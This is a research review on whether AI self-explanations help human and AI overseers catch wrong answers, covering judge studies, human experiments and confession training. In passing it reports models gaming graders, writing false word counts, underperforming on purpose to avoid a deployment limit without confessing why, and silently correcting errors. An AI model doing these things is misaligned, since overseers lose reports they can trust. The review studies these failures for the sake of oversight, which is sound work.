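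Omissions were especially hard to catch. On a set of difficult pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge overall, at 76.3%. But when the worse answer's fault was a missing qualification, it chose the better answer only 36.7% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. There were only 30 such pairs, so the figure is uncertain. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found similar trouble in people, who detected omissions less reliably than contradictions or invented facts. In the aorta example, the explanation that leaves out the referral note also leaves out the back pain and the uneven blood pressure, so a checker can find the problem only by reading the patient's notes.

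### Has the signal weakened?

For a given judge, errors by stronger models seem harder to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested judges on solutions from models of different abilities. When stronger models wrote the solutions, the judges rejected a much smaller share of the wrong ones but still recognized most of the right ones. One reason is that weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes, and stronger models do so less.

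Tu and colleagues found something similar. Seeing reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3.1 made every judge more likely to accept the answers, including the strong judges that Qwen3-8B's reasoning had made stricter. The researchers suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks convincing even when its answer is wrong.

Fluency is probably not the only cause, since the questions a stronger model still gets wrong tend to be harder for the judge too. To separate the effects of fluency and difficulty, researchers would need to compare explanations from weak and strong models on questions that both got wrong.

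The signal doesn't always weaken as models improve. Ye and Durrett also tested text-davinci-002, a more capable OpenAI model, on their puzzles. When it answered before explaining, about 85% of its wrong answers had nonfactual explanations, compared with under 2% of its right ones, so a false fact was even stronger evidence of an error than it had been for InstructGPT. The ratio of about six for mistakes in GPT-5's critical steps, from the radiology cases of Yao and colleagues, can't be compared with the 3.6 for GPT-4, because the judge of GPT-5's steps had seen the published discussions, while the physicians who assessed GPT-4 had seen no answers.

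Judges are also improving, so an overseer using the latest judge on the latest model may be no worse off than before. But most of the judges' mistakes may still be wrong answers they accepted. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small AI judges, these made up 60% to 65% of the best judges' mistakes.

### Quoting the evidence

An explanation may be easier to check if it quotes the source instead of describing it. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) illustrates this with an invented example in which a content moderation model removes a comment that uses a swear word to praise a barbecue restaurant. The model explains in its own words that the comment contains the swear word, which it calls a personal attack. Someone who reads only this explanation has no reason to object. If the model has to quote the comment instead, the reader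 can see at once that it doesn't attack anyone.

This example shows how quoting could help, but it is not evidence that readers catch more errors. In their experiments, Elbakian and Carton asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to quote passages that supported their answers, and compared those passages with ones that people had marked. A score of 1 means a perfect match. The results depended heavily on the task:

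| Task | Model | Match, right answers | Match, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting personal attacks | GPT-4 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Checking scientific claims | GPT-4 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Reading comprehension | Gemini | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Checking health claims | Gemini | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The gap for personal attacks is large partly because of how it was measured. People marked passages only in comments that were attacks, so if a model wrongly called a harmless comment an attack, anything it quoted counted as a mismatch. An overseer also would not have the marked passages to compare with.

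Quoting does make invented evidence easy to catch, because software can search the source for the quoted words. A model that invents a heart scan has nothing genuine to quote. On most of the tasks, GPT-4 and Gemini nearly always produced at least one genuine quotation. But on long scientific articles, GPT-4 produced none 40% of the time, and Gemini produced none 25% of the time.

Genuine evidence can also make a wrong answer more convincing. For questions about objects in photographs, Cai and colleagues drew a red box around the object the answer named, which is similar to quoting. Judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers when they saw the answer alone, 57.5% when they also saw an explanation, and 50.3% when they saw both the explanation and the box. The box showed that the object was in the picture, but not that it was the object the question asked about. Likewise, a model could accurately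 quote the aorta patient's age, smoking and chest pain in support of a heart attack, but leave out the evidence for a torn aorta.

### Cheaper signals

Reading an explanation takes effort, so it should be compared with easier ways of finding errors, such as checking the probability the model assigns to its own answer. Ye and Durrett also trained a version of their calibrator that used only the model's probabilities. On e-SNLI, the full calibrator improved the result from 59.4% to 68.5%, and the probability-only version reached 65.4%, achieving about two thirds of that improvement. With only 32 training examples, adding the explanation score made no difference.

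On HotpotQA, the researchers ranked answers from most to least trustworthy and measured accuracy as the model answered more of the questions. Averaged over the whole range, accuracy was 64.4% when they ranked by the model's probabilities alone and 68.8% when they added the explanation score. The explanations therefore contained some information that the probabilities lacked, at least for this older model and this very crude scoring method.

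A user who can't see the probabilities can ask the model how confident it is, but this may not help much. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, the few low-confidence answers were right more often than the high-confidence ones.

Another option is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. If a model diagnosed a heart attack in six runs out of ten and a torn aorta in the other four, a physician would know to look more closely without reading any explanation. The judge studies described here compare explanations with no explanation, so they don't show whether an explanation would add anything to this check. An explanation is most likely to help when the model makes the same mistake every time. A model that treats a blood pressure gap of 40 as normal might diagnose a heart attack in all ten runs, and only its explanation would show the physician that it had misjudged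 the gap.

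## Do explanations help people catch wrong answers?

In most experiments, explanations lead people to accept more right answers but not to catch more wrong ones, and sometimes they catch fewer. People catch more wrong answers when an explanation contradicts itself, when it argues against the answer as well as for it, or when it makes the answer quick to check. Arguments against the answer also lead people to reject some right answers.

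### Readers who could not solve the problem

Palod and colleagues tested people who had little except the explanation to help them judge an answer. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

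Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the model's answers, one also saw its full reasoning, and one saw a summary of that reasoning. The fourth saw a one-sided explanation arguing that the answer was correct, and the fifth saw a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations after the answer, so strictly speaking they are not self-explanations.

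| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 | 41.9% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 | 40.9% |

The share of wrong answers that readers accepted can also be calculated using false trust. Readers who saw only the answers accepted 57.3% of them, and 47.3% of the accepted answers were wrong. Half of all the answers were wrong, so these readers accepted 54.2% of the wrong ones (0.573 × 0.473 ÷ 0.5).

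Palod and colleagues conclude that full reasoning and one-sided explanations make people accept more answers, right or wrong, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only weakly support these conclusions. Full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong ones by about 4. Every kind of explanation widened the gap between the two acceptance rates, and full reasoning widened it as much as two-sided explanations did. False trust was also lower in all four groups that saw explanations, although the paper's introduction reports that it rose.

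The study is too small to show whether explanations help people catch wrong answers. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments, so it is uncertain by about 10 points either way, and the difference between two groups is uncertain by about 14. The largest change for wrong answers was 7 points, which could easily be chance. The increases of 14 and 15 points for right answers are at the edge of what chance could produce. Each person made four judgments, which probably resemble each other, and this makes all the figures less certain. To detect a 7-point change reliably, the researchers would have needed roughly 185 people in each group.

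Readers also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They accepted 87% of answers when they found the full reasoning helpful and 36% when they did not. The published rates imply that readers who found it helpful accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones, so finding the reasoning helpful was almost no guide to whether the answer was right. Readers who found it unhelpful accepted about 53% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. Some readers may have decided that an answer was right before calling the reasoning helpful.

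*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) found a similar pattern among 136 people answering questions about short texts. Those who trusted the AI less and were less satisfied with its explanations tended to do better. But the AI was wrong half the time, as in Palod and colleagues' study, so distrust was more useful than it would be with a more accurate model.

### Larger studies of one-sided explanations

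In a larger experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight everyday factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI system called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Some of its responses included an explanation, some included links to sources, and some included both. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to argue for the right or the wrong answer as needed, so the wrong answers were not its own mistakes.

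| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by almost 5. Each figure is based on 308 judgments, so the smaller increase could be chance. When people saw sources without an explanation, they accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. But when they had both sources and an explanation, they accepted nearly as many wrong answers as when they saw only the answer.

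*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports much the same effect. People followed correct AI advice 69.9% of the time without explanations and 74.6% with them. They overrode incorrect advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In these studies, explanations increased people's acceptance mostly of right answers. By contrast, the AI judges described in the previous section accepted many more wrong answers on average when they saw an explanation. Accepting more right answers improves accuracy, but it does little for an overseer whose main concern is errors, because people accepted more than half of the wrong answers with or without an explanation.

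### Flaws that readers notice

Some of the wrong explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment contradicted themselves. In the Brazil example, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

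This difference is real, but people still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction, only slightly below the 73% they accepted with no explanation. The contradictions occurred in explanations for just three of the twelve questions, and the answers to those questions may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so we can't tell from the study how many right answers people would reject because of one.

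*Critical or Compliant?* provides a more controlled test. The researchers showed 800 people one case each, consisting of a picture, a short description of a social situation, and a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behavior in it was morally acceptable. In some cases, the researchers had planted one flaw in the reasoning by leaving out an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. The table shows how often people said that the reasoning contained an error. A verdict on the behavior counts as right if it matches the human annotators' label.

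| Reasoning | All verdicts | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Step left out | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

People reported more errors when the verdict was wrong, even in clean reasoning. They reported errors in contradictory reasoning more often than in clean reasoning, by 51 points when the verdict was right and 55 points when it was wrong. For reasoning with missing steps, the differences were 27 and 21 points. Disagreeing with a verdict seems to have made people more suspicious but not much better at telling flawed reasoning from clean.

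The "clean" row also shows a limit of relying on flaws in the reasoning to catch wrong verdicts. When the verdict was wrong but the researchers had found no flaw in the reasoning, 73% of people found none either. In moral cases, some of these people may have been right, since the labels reflect what annotators agreed on rather than established fact.

People who missed a planted flaw agreed with the verdict more than people who noticed one. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who noticed a flaw rated their agreement at 3.30 on average. Those who missed it averaged 4.08, close to the 4.21 of people shown reasoning with no planted flaw.

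People also reported errors more often when the reasoning used cautious words such as "possibly" (50.4% of cases) than when it used confident ones such as "definitely" (40.5%). These averages seem to include reasoning with no errors, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms.

The layout of the reasoning can also make a flaw easier or harder to find. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats in a study of 50 people, including a plain chain of thought, a plan followed by its steps, and a problem split into smaller ones. People preferred the plans and the smaller problems, but they were better at finding planted errors in the plain chain of thought. They also flagged correct reasoning as wrong more often in the formats they preferred. The researchers used only problems that the model had answered correctly in every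 format, so the study tests whether people can find a faulty step, not whether they reject wrong answers.

Missing steps are the most worrying type of flaw in *Critical or Compliant?* because people noticed them least and they were also the most common flaw in the explanations it examined from six models. One way to bring out missing evidence, such as the back pain in the torn-aorta example, is to also ask the model for the case against its answer.

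### Arguments for and against

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared one-sided and two-sided explanations in fact-checking. Eighty people judged whether claims based on Wikipedia were true. The claims were hard to judge because they came from a game in which players try to fool each other. ChatGPT's one-sided explanations gave a verdict and reasons for it. In the two-sided version, ChatGPT argued that the claim was true and then that it was false, and people did not see which side it favored. Other groups saw passages from Wikipedia, with or without a one-sided explanation.

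| What people saw | Correct judgments when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Correct judgments when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, people who read its one-sided explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim. But a bare verdict of "false" might have misled them almost as much. The study had no group that saw the verdict without the explanation, so its results don't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict. The experiments by Palod and by Kim included such a group.

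Two-sided explanations raised accuracy by 21 points when the one-sided verdict was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when that verdict was right. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, two-sided explanations are better only when the model is wrong more than 40% of the time. ChatGPT was wrong about 22% of the claims, so people made more correct judgments overall with one-sided explanations. An overseer might still prefer two-sided explanations if accepting an error is much worse than rejecting a right answer, as it would be for the patient with the torn aorta.

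Palod and colleagues found similar results. Compared with one-sided explanations, two-sided ones lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points and of right answers by 6, though both differences could be due to chance. Readers accepted slightly more right answers with two-sided explanations than with the answer alone.

When people in the study by Si and colleagues saw two-sided explanations, they most often chose the side that seemed more convincing. In about a quarter of the reasons they gave, they said that both sides had reached the same conclusion, which made the right answer obvious. This happened because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the false side even when told to. A newer model that can argue well for either side might not reveal the answer this way, so two-sided explanations could help less as models improve.

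Readers may also need to know the facts to choose between two good arguments. For example, ChatGPT argued both for and against the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins. It cited Wikipedia both times, for third place in one argument and fifth in the other, and the wrong argument misled some people.

The case against a right answer can be easier to dismiss. Palod and colleagues include an example in which the model correctly solved a calculus problem. The argument against the solution listed mistakes people could make, such as forgetting to halve a result, but identified none in the solution itself. A careful reader could take the lack of a specific error as a sign that the answer was right, but someone less careful might reject the answer after seeing a list of errors.

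None of these experiments tested whether two-sided explanations reveal evidence that a one-sided explanation leaves out. Asking a model to argue against a heart attack might lead it to mention the back pain and the uneven blood pressure. But if the model had misread a pressure gap of 40 as normal, it might leave the gap out of both arguments.

### The cost of checking

People often accept an AI's answer without using the explanation to check it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that this happens because people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will trust the AI instead. An explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

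They tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people, using mazes like the one in Fok and Weld's example. A simulated AI chose one of four exits as the answer and was correct 80% of the time. In some groups, it also highlighted its path through the maze. Whenever the answer was wrong, the path crossed a wall.

In small and medium mazes, highlighting the path made no clear difference to how many wrong answers people accepted. In large mazes, which take a long time to solve unaided, people who saw the path accepted fewer of them. They also chose the right exit more often overall. Since most of the AI's answers were right, this suggests they caught the errors without also rejecting many right ones.

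The path helped only if it was easy to follow. When the researchers wrote it out as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up"), people accepted about as many wrong answers as when they had no explanation. The list contained the same information, but people had to trace it through the maze themselves. In another version, the researchers turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, which made the error almost impossible to miss. People accepted none of the wrong answers in this version, but only 15 people saw it.

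In another experiment, people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when each maze they got right earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. So some people who accept an AI's errors could find them but decide that looking is not worth the effort.

Mazes are a best case for explanations, and explanations for real-world tasks are rarely as easy to judge. In a maze, a path is wrong exactly when it crosses a wall, and anyone can recognize a wall.

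The same account may explain why sources had a limited effect in the study by Kim and colleagues. Checking a source still takes effort, and 189 of the 308 people never clicked a link. When the answer was wrong, people who clicked a source ended up with the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but did not click. Part of that gap may be due to other differences between people who click and people who don't. People clicked slightly less often when they also had an explanation, perhaps because it made clicking seem unnecessary, though this difference could be chance.

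In the study by Si and colleagues, fact-checkers spent about 2.5 minutes on each claim when they had Wikipedia passages and 1 minute when they had a one-sided explanation. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but the group with passages did much better when ChatGPT was wrong. Adding the one-sided explanation to the passages seems to have undone some of this benefit, as it did with Theta's sources.

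Sources help only if they are good and people read them. The sources in Kim's experiment were real and mostly accurate. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can increase trust even when they only weakly support the answer.

### When explanations helped with both

The most encouraging result comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave groups of 20 university students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, along with ChatGPT's answers, six right and four wrong. The table shows how often students followed a right answer, and how often they rejected a wrong one and found the right answer themselves.

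| What students saw | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and ChatGPT's probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |

With ChatGPT's explanations, students did much better on both right and wrong answers, but they still left more than half of the errors uncorrected. The result depends on only four wrong answers, which every student saw, and explanations of other errors might have been more misleading.

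Explanations did not help people catch the AI's wrong answers in an experiment with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing picture in a pattern. The 27 students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, either written or a map of the parts of the image that mattered to the AI. When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell slightly, from 64.8% to 62.0%. The students were nonetheless more confident in their answers after seeing the explanation.

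Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit written questions better than visual puzzles, where readers have to translate the words back into shapes. This resembles the difference between the highlighted path and the written directions in the maze experiments. The two tasks also used different AI models, so the quality of the explanations may account for some of the difference between their results.

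The LSAT result is harder to reconcile with the effort of checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues would expect explanations to help little with reading-comprehension questions because, they argue, checking an explanation takes about as much effort as finding the answer. LSAT questions also require working through a passage. Perhaps ChatGPT's explanations made the structure of the argument clear enough to save students much of that effort, or perhaps the students had more reason to try, since each correct answer earned them money.

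### What the reader already knows

A reader's knowledge changes what an explanation can add. Before seeing each answer, the readers in the study by Palod and colleagues said whether they knew how to solve the problem. The table shows the share of judgments they got right:

| What readers saw | "I know the answer immediately" | "I might be able to solve it" | "I cannot solve this" |
|---|---|---|---|
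| Answer alone | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Full reasoning | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of reasoning | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

Readers who thought they knew the answer did best without an explanation, while the others did better with one. Two-sided explanations most helped readers who thought they might be able to solve the problem, perhaps because they knew enough to weigh the arguments but not enough to manage without them. The same arguments may have led readers who thought they knew the answer to doubt correct judgments. Each group made only about 200 judgments, split across the three columns, so these differences are suggestive at best.

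Experts, such as the physicians who checked GPT-4's reasoning, might benefit more from explanations. These experiments provide little evidence about that because they tested students, high-school graduates and people recruited online.

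## Will a model report its own error when asked?

Models usually recognize their deliberate errors but accept most of their unintentional ones as correct. In two studies of unintentional errors, models that checked their own wrong answers accepted about 70% of them. OpenAI has trained a model to report when it breaks its instructions, and most of the failures it leaves out are ones it did not detect.

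An overseer can ask a model to check its answer, to report whether it followed its instructions, or to explain an error after being told the right answer. In the torn-aorta example, these requests might be "Is a heart attack the right diagnosis?", "Did you use only what is in the patient's notes?" and "The patient had a torn aorta. Why did you say heart attack?" Checking requires the model to find the error. Reporting a broken instruction may only require it to disclose information it already has. Explaining the error requires neither, and it can't help anyone detect the error because the overseer already knows about it.

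### Flaws written to order

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to write flawed answers and then judge them. For example, they told a model to answer a question wrongly and defend the answer with confident but mistaken reasoning. The same model then saw the question and the answer, and had to say whether both the answer and the reasoning were wrong. Other tests used different combinations:

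| What the model wrote on request | What it then had to confirm | How often it did |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, wrong reasons | Both are wrong | 90% |
| Right answer, wrong reasons | The answer is right but the reasons are wrong | 79% |
| Right answer, incomplete reasons | The answer is right but the reasons are incomplete | 46% |
| Right answer, right reasons | Both are right | 83% |

The models behind these averages differed widely. GPT-4o recognized the wrong reasons behind its right answers every time, while GPT-5 did so 47% of the time.

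These figures are not miss rates. "Yes" was the expected reply in every test, so a model that always agreed would have scored 100%. The models also may not have written what the researchers asked for. If a model was asked for incomplete reasons but gave complete ones, it was right to say they were complete, but the study counted that answer as a failure.

The bigger limitation is that the errors were deliberate. When a model got an original multiple-choice question wrong, Mancoridis and Hitzig left that question out. This filter is much like correct-only scoring, and it removes the unintended mistakes that an overseer most needs a model to catch.

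A model that agrees with itself may be repeating its mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared models' consistency across their twelve tests with how often the models reproduced medical errors that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models reproduced more of these errors, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' scores on medical exam questions. Within a single model, though, consistency on a topic did not predict errors on that topic.

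### Mistakes the model believes

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested sincere mistakes. Google's Gemma 3 27B answered about 7,200 trivia questions, 75.5% of them correctly, and then judged its own answers. It accepted 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. For 1,000 answers, that gives:

| | Model accepts its answer | Model rejects its answer |
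|---|---|---|
| Right answers (755) | 740 | 15 |
| Wrong answers (245) | 167 | 78 |
| Share that are wrong | 18% | 84% |

When Gemma rejects its own answer, the answer is very probably wrong. When it accepts an answer, the chance of an error falls only from about 25% to 18%. An overseer could therefore use self-checking to find some errors, but passing the check is only weak evidence that an answer is right.

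Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers supplied by the researchers than its own. Its d′, a measure of how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones, was 1.67 for its own answers. With the supplied wrong answers, d′ ranged from 2.57 for the most plausible to 5.08 for unrelated ones.

Gemma's verdict also seemed largely settled before anyone asked for it. The researchers recorded the model's activations right after it answered, before they asked it to check the answer. These activations predicted which errors it would later catch much better than its stated confidence and the probabilities of its words did. Asking for a check may therefore mostly bring out a judgment the model has already formed.

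Models also accept most of their mistakes about medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six open models answer questions about scans and other medical images, then check their answers in a new conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Each model also judged wrong answers from the other five without being told which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than the others' errors, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were.

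The odds ratios for this preference ranged from 2.32 to 8.53. If a model accepted half of another model's errors, it would accept about 70% of its own comparable errors at the low end of that range and about 90% at the high end.

Having the models solve the problem again without seeing their first answer did not help much, because they repeated the same or a compatible error 79.0% of the time. Jin and colleagues had more success when they turned the disagreement between the old answer and a new one into a narrow question about the image. A fresh copy of the model answered that question without seeing either diagnosis, and its observation determined whether the original answer was kept. An early version of this method overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but also 12.1% of the right ones.

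A model can keep accepting its wrong answers when it uses its own verdicts as feedback. After five rounds of checking and revising, the models had corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of their initially wrong answers, depending on the question set. Between 67% and 96% were still wrong and still accepted.

Models recognized 90% of deliberate errors but missed about 70% of sincere ones. This gap is partly due to the choice of models, since Mancoridis and Hitzig tested leading commercial systems while the studies of sincere mistakes used smaller open ones. But MiMo-v2.5-Pro, a stronger model, also had trouble with its own mistakes in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), which looked at incorrect programs that pass their automatic tests. Given one such program and one correct program, both its own, it would rate the correct one higher only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even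 this may overstate its ability to spot faulty programs, because much of the signal came from differences between tasks.

### Whose mistake does it look like?

Models sometimes notice an error in their own reasoning without mentioning it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted mistakes such as "5 × 16 = 96" in what looked like a model's earlier thoughts and asked it to check the work. Models often reached the right final answer without pointing out the mistake, so an overseer reading the response would not learn that anything had gone wrong.

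The researchers then showed each model the same false claim again, labeled as a user's message, the output of a tool or an entry in the system's memory. They tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. In 10 of the combinations, at least one label clearly increased how often the model openly rejected the claim, and the most effective label raised the rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. On arithmetic, Llama 3.3 70B never rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's own thoughts, but rejected it about 87% of the time when it also appeared as a memory entry.

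Part of this improvement came from drawing attention to the claim by repeating it, which the comparison condition did not do. For one model, Chen and colleagues also repeated the claim inside brackets or other markers that did not attribute it to anyone. This produced a smaller improvement than the label did.

Changing the label is less likely to help with sincere mistakes. The models could often solve the problems that contained the planted errors, so they were capable of rejecting those errors. In the medical image study, the models were not told whose answers they were judging and still favored their own errors. If a model treats a gap of 40 between the arms as normal, it will probably accept that claim from a user too.

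### Training a model to confess

A model may detect that it has broken an instruction and still not report it, because training usually rewards answers that look good. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to change this incentive. After answering, the model receives a request for a "confession", a report of which instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties. During training, another model scores the confession only for honesty, and admitting a violation does not reduce the reward for the original answer.

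In OpenAI's example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the true counts were different. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the word-count requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior, such as cheating on a test or making up facts. Averaged over these tests, the reported probability that the model failed to follow instructions and then did not confess (a "false negative") was 4.4%.

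This is not the miss rate, because it counts unreported failures as a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong. The miss rate counts them as a share of failures only, so the same 4.4% can correspond to very different miss rates, depending on how often the model fails:

| Share of cases where the model fails | Share where it fails and does not confess | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
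| 50% | 4.4% | 9% |
| 20% | 4.4% | 22% |
| 10% | 4.4% | 44% |
| 5% | 4.4% | 88% |

Averaging over several tests makes the figure even harder to interpret. If a model fails on only 4% of the cases in one test and confesses to none of those failures, that test still enters the average as a reassuringly low 4%. To compare confessions with other ways of catching errors, an overseer would need each test's failure rate and miss rate, along with how often the model confesses to something it did not do.

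### Why would a model confess?

Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is the easiest way to earn the reward for a confession. In their example, an honest attempt at a programming task has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so the model does better by cheating. When it then has to confess, it could try to fool the judge of the confession, with perhaps the same 50% chance of success. It could also admit the trick and show how it worked, which the judge can easily confirm. Admitting the trick earns more if it convinces the judge more than half of the time.

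OpenAI tested this by using a weak model to score both the answers and the confessions on the sentence-length task. The model being trained learned to fool this judge about its answers, but its confessions became more accurate. By the end of training, they reported nearly all of its failures to meet the word counts.

The argument assumes that the model has evidence of what it did wrong. A model that has cheated can point to the trick, but one that is sincerely mistaken has no such evidence. It will report that it followed the instruction to answer correctly, and a judge that also cannot solve the problem may reward this report as honest. According to OpenAI, in almost all of the failures that the model did not confess, the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realize it had made a mistake.

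Training may improve a model's confessions without making the model more honest. The tests provoke bad behavior in the answer, but they may put little pressure on the model to lie about it afterward. If the model was already willing to confess, training may only have taught it to write more thorough reports. A clearer test would start with a model that hides its violations when asked about them and check whether confession training makes it admit them.

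In follow-up results from Barak and colleagues, a newer version of the training had little effect on reports when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the model more often said that it had failed to meet a requirement and less often said that it was unsure. Honesty or thoroughness could explain this change, which is useful to an overseer either way.

Results seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. This gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. In most of the cases counted as misses, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say that it was trying to stay under the limit. A self-explanation is supposed to give the reason for the behavior, so a good confession may still be an incomplete explanation.

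Barak and colleagues also note that a model might honestly answer the questions in a confession but leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. They suggest using confessions alongside the chain of thought, which does not follow a fixed list of questions.

### Explaining an error after learning of it

A model that is told the right answer can usually give a convincing explanation of its error. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested how such explanations relate to the model's performance. Three people aged 17, 28 and 45 had answered an exam question about happiness. The 17-year-old's answer was formal and cautious, while the 45-year-old's mentioned hockey tickets. Six models had to match each answer to the writer's age and gender. In 603 sessions, Lee told the model the correct matches and asked it to explain its choices.

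Lee counted the explanations that contained "stereotype" or a related word. The accuracy and confidence figures below come from sessions where the models received no information about where the answers came from:

| Model | Correct matches | Average confidence | Explanations mentioning stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
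| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

DeepSeek V4 named the problem most often but had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence. Lee concludes that the model that described the bias best was also the most affected by it, and that how well a model diagnoses its errors does not indicate how well it judges.

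This conclusion depends heavily on DeepSeek. Among the other five models, the more accurate ones generally mentioned stereotypes more often. GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate as DeepSeek but mentioned stereotypes in only two explanations. The counts do not show whether a model was attributing errors to its own reasoning, and the more accurate models had fewer errors to explain. With only three texts, the study shows that a fluent diagnosis and poor judgment can occur together, but not how often.

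A model can easily produce a fluent explanation of its error once it has the correct answer. Anyone who learns that a teenager wrote the most formal answer can guess that the model associated formality with older writers. That explanation may be correct, but the model could have written it without using any information about how it made its original choice.

The study also does not show that DeepSeek ignored its own diagnosis, because each session started afresh and what the model wrote in one could not affect its choices in another. Lee suggests staying in the same session after the explanation and showing the same texts in a new order. But by then the session would have revealed who wrote each text, so new texts would better test whether the model could apply its explanation.

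### Which errors can a self-report reach?

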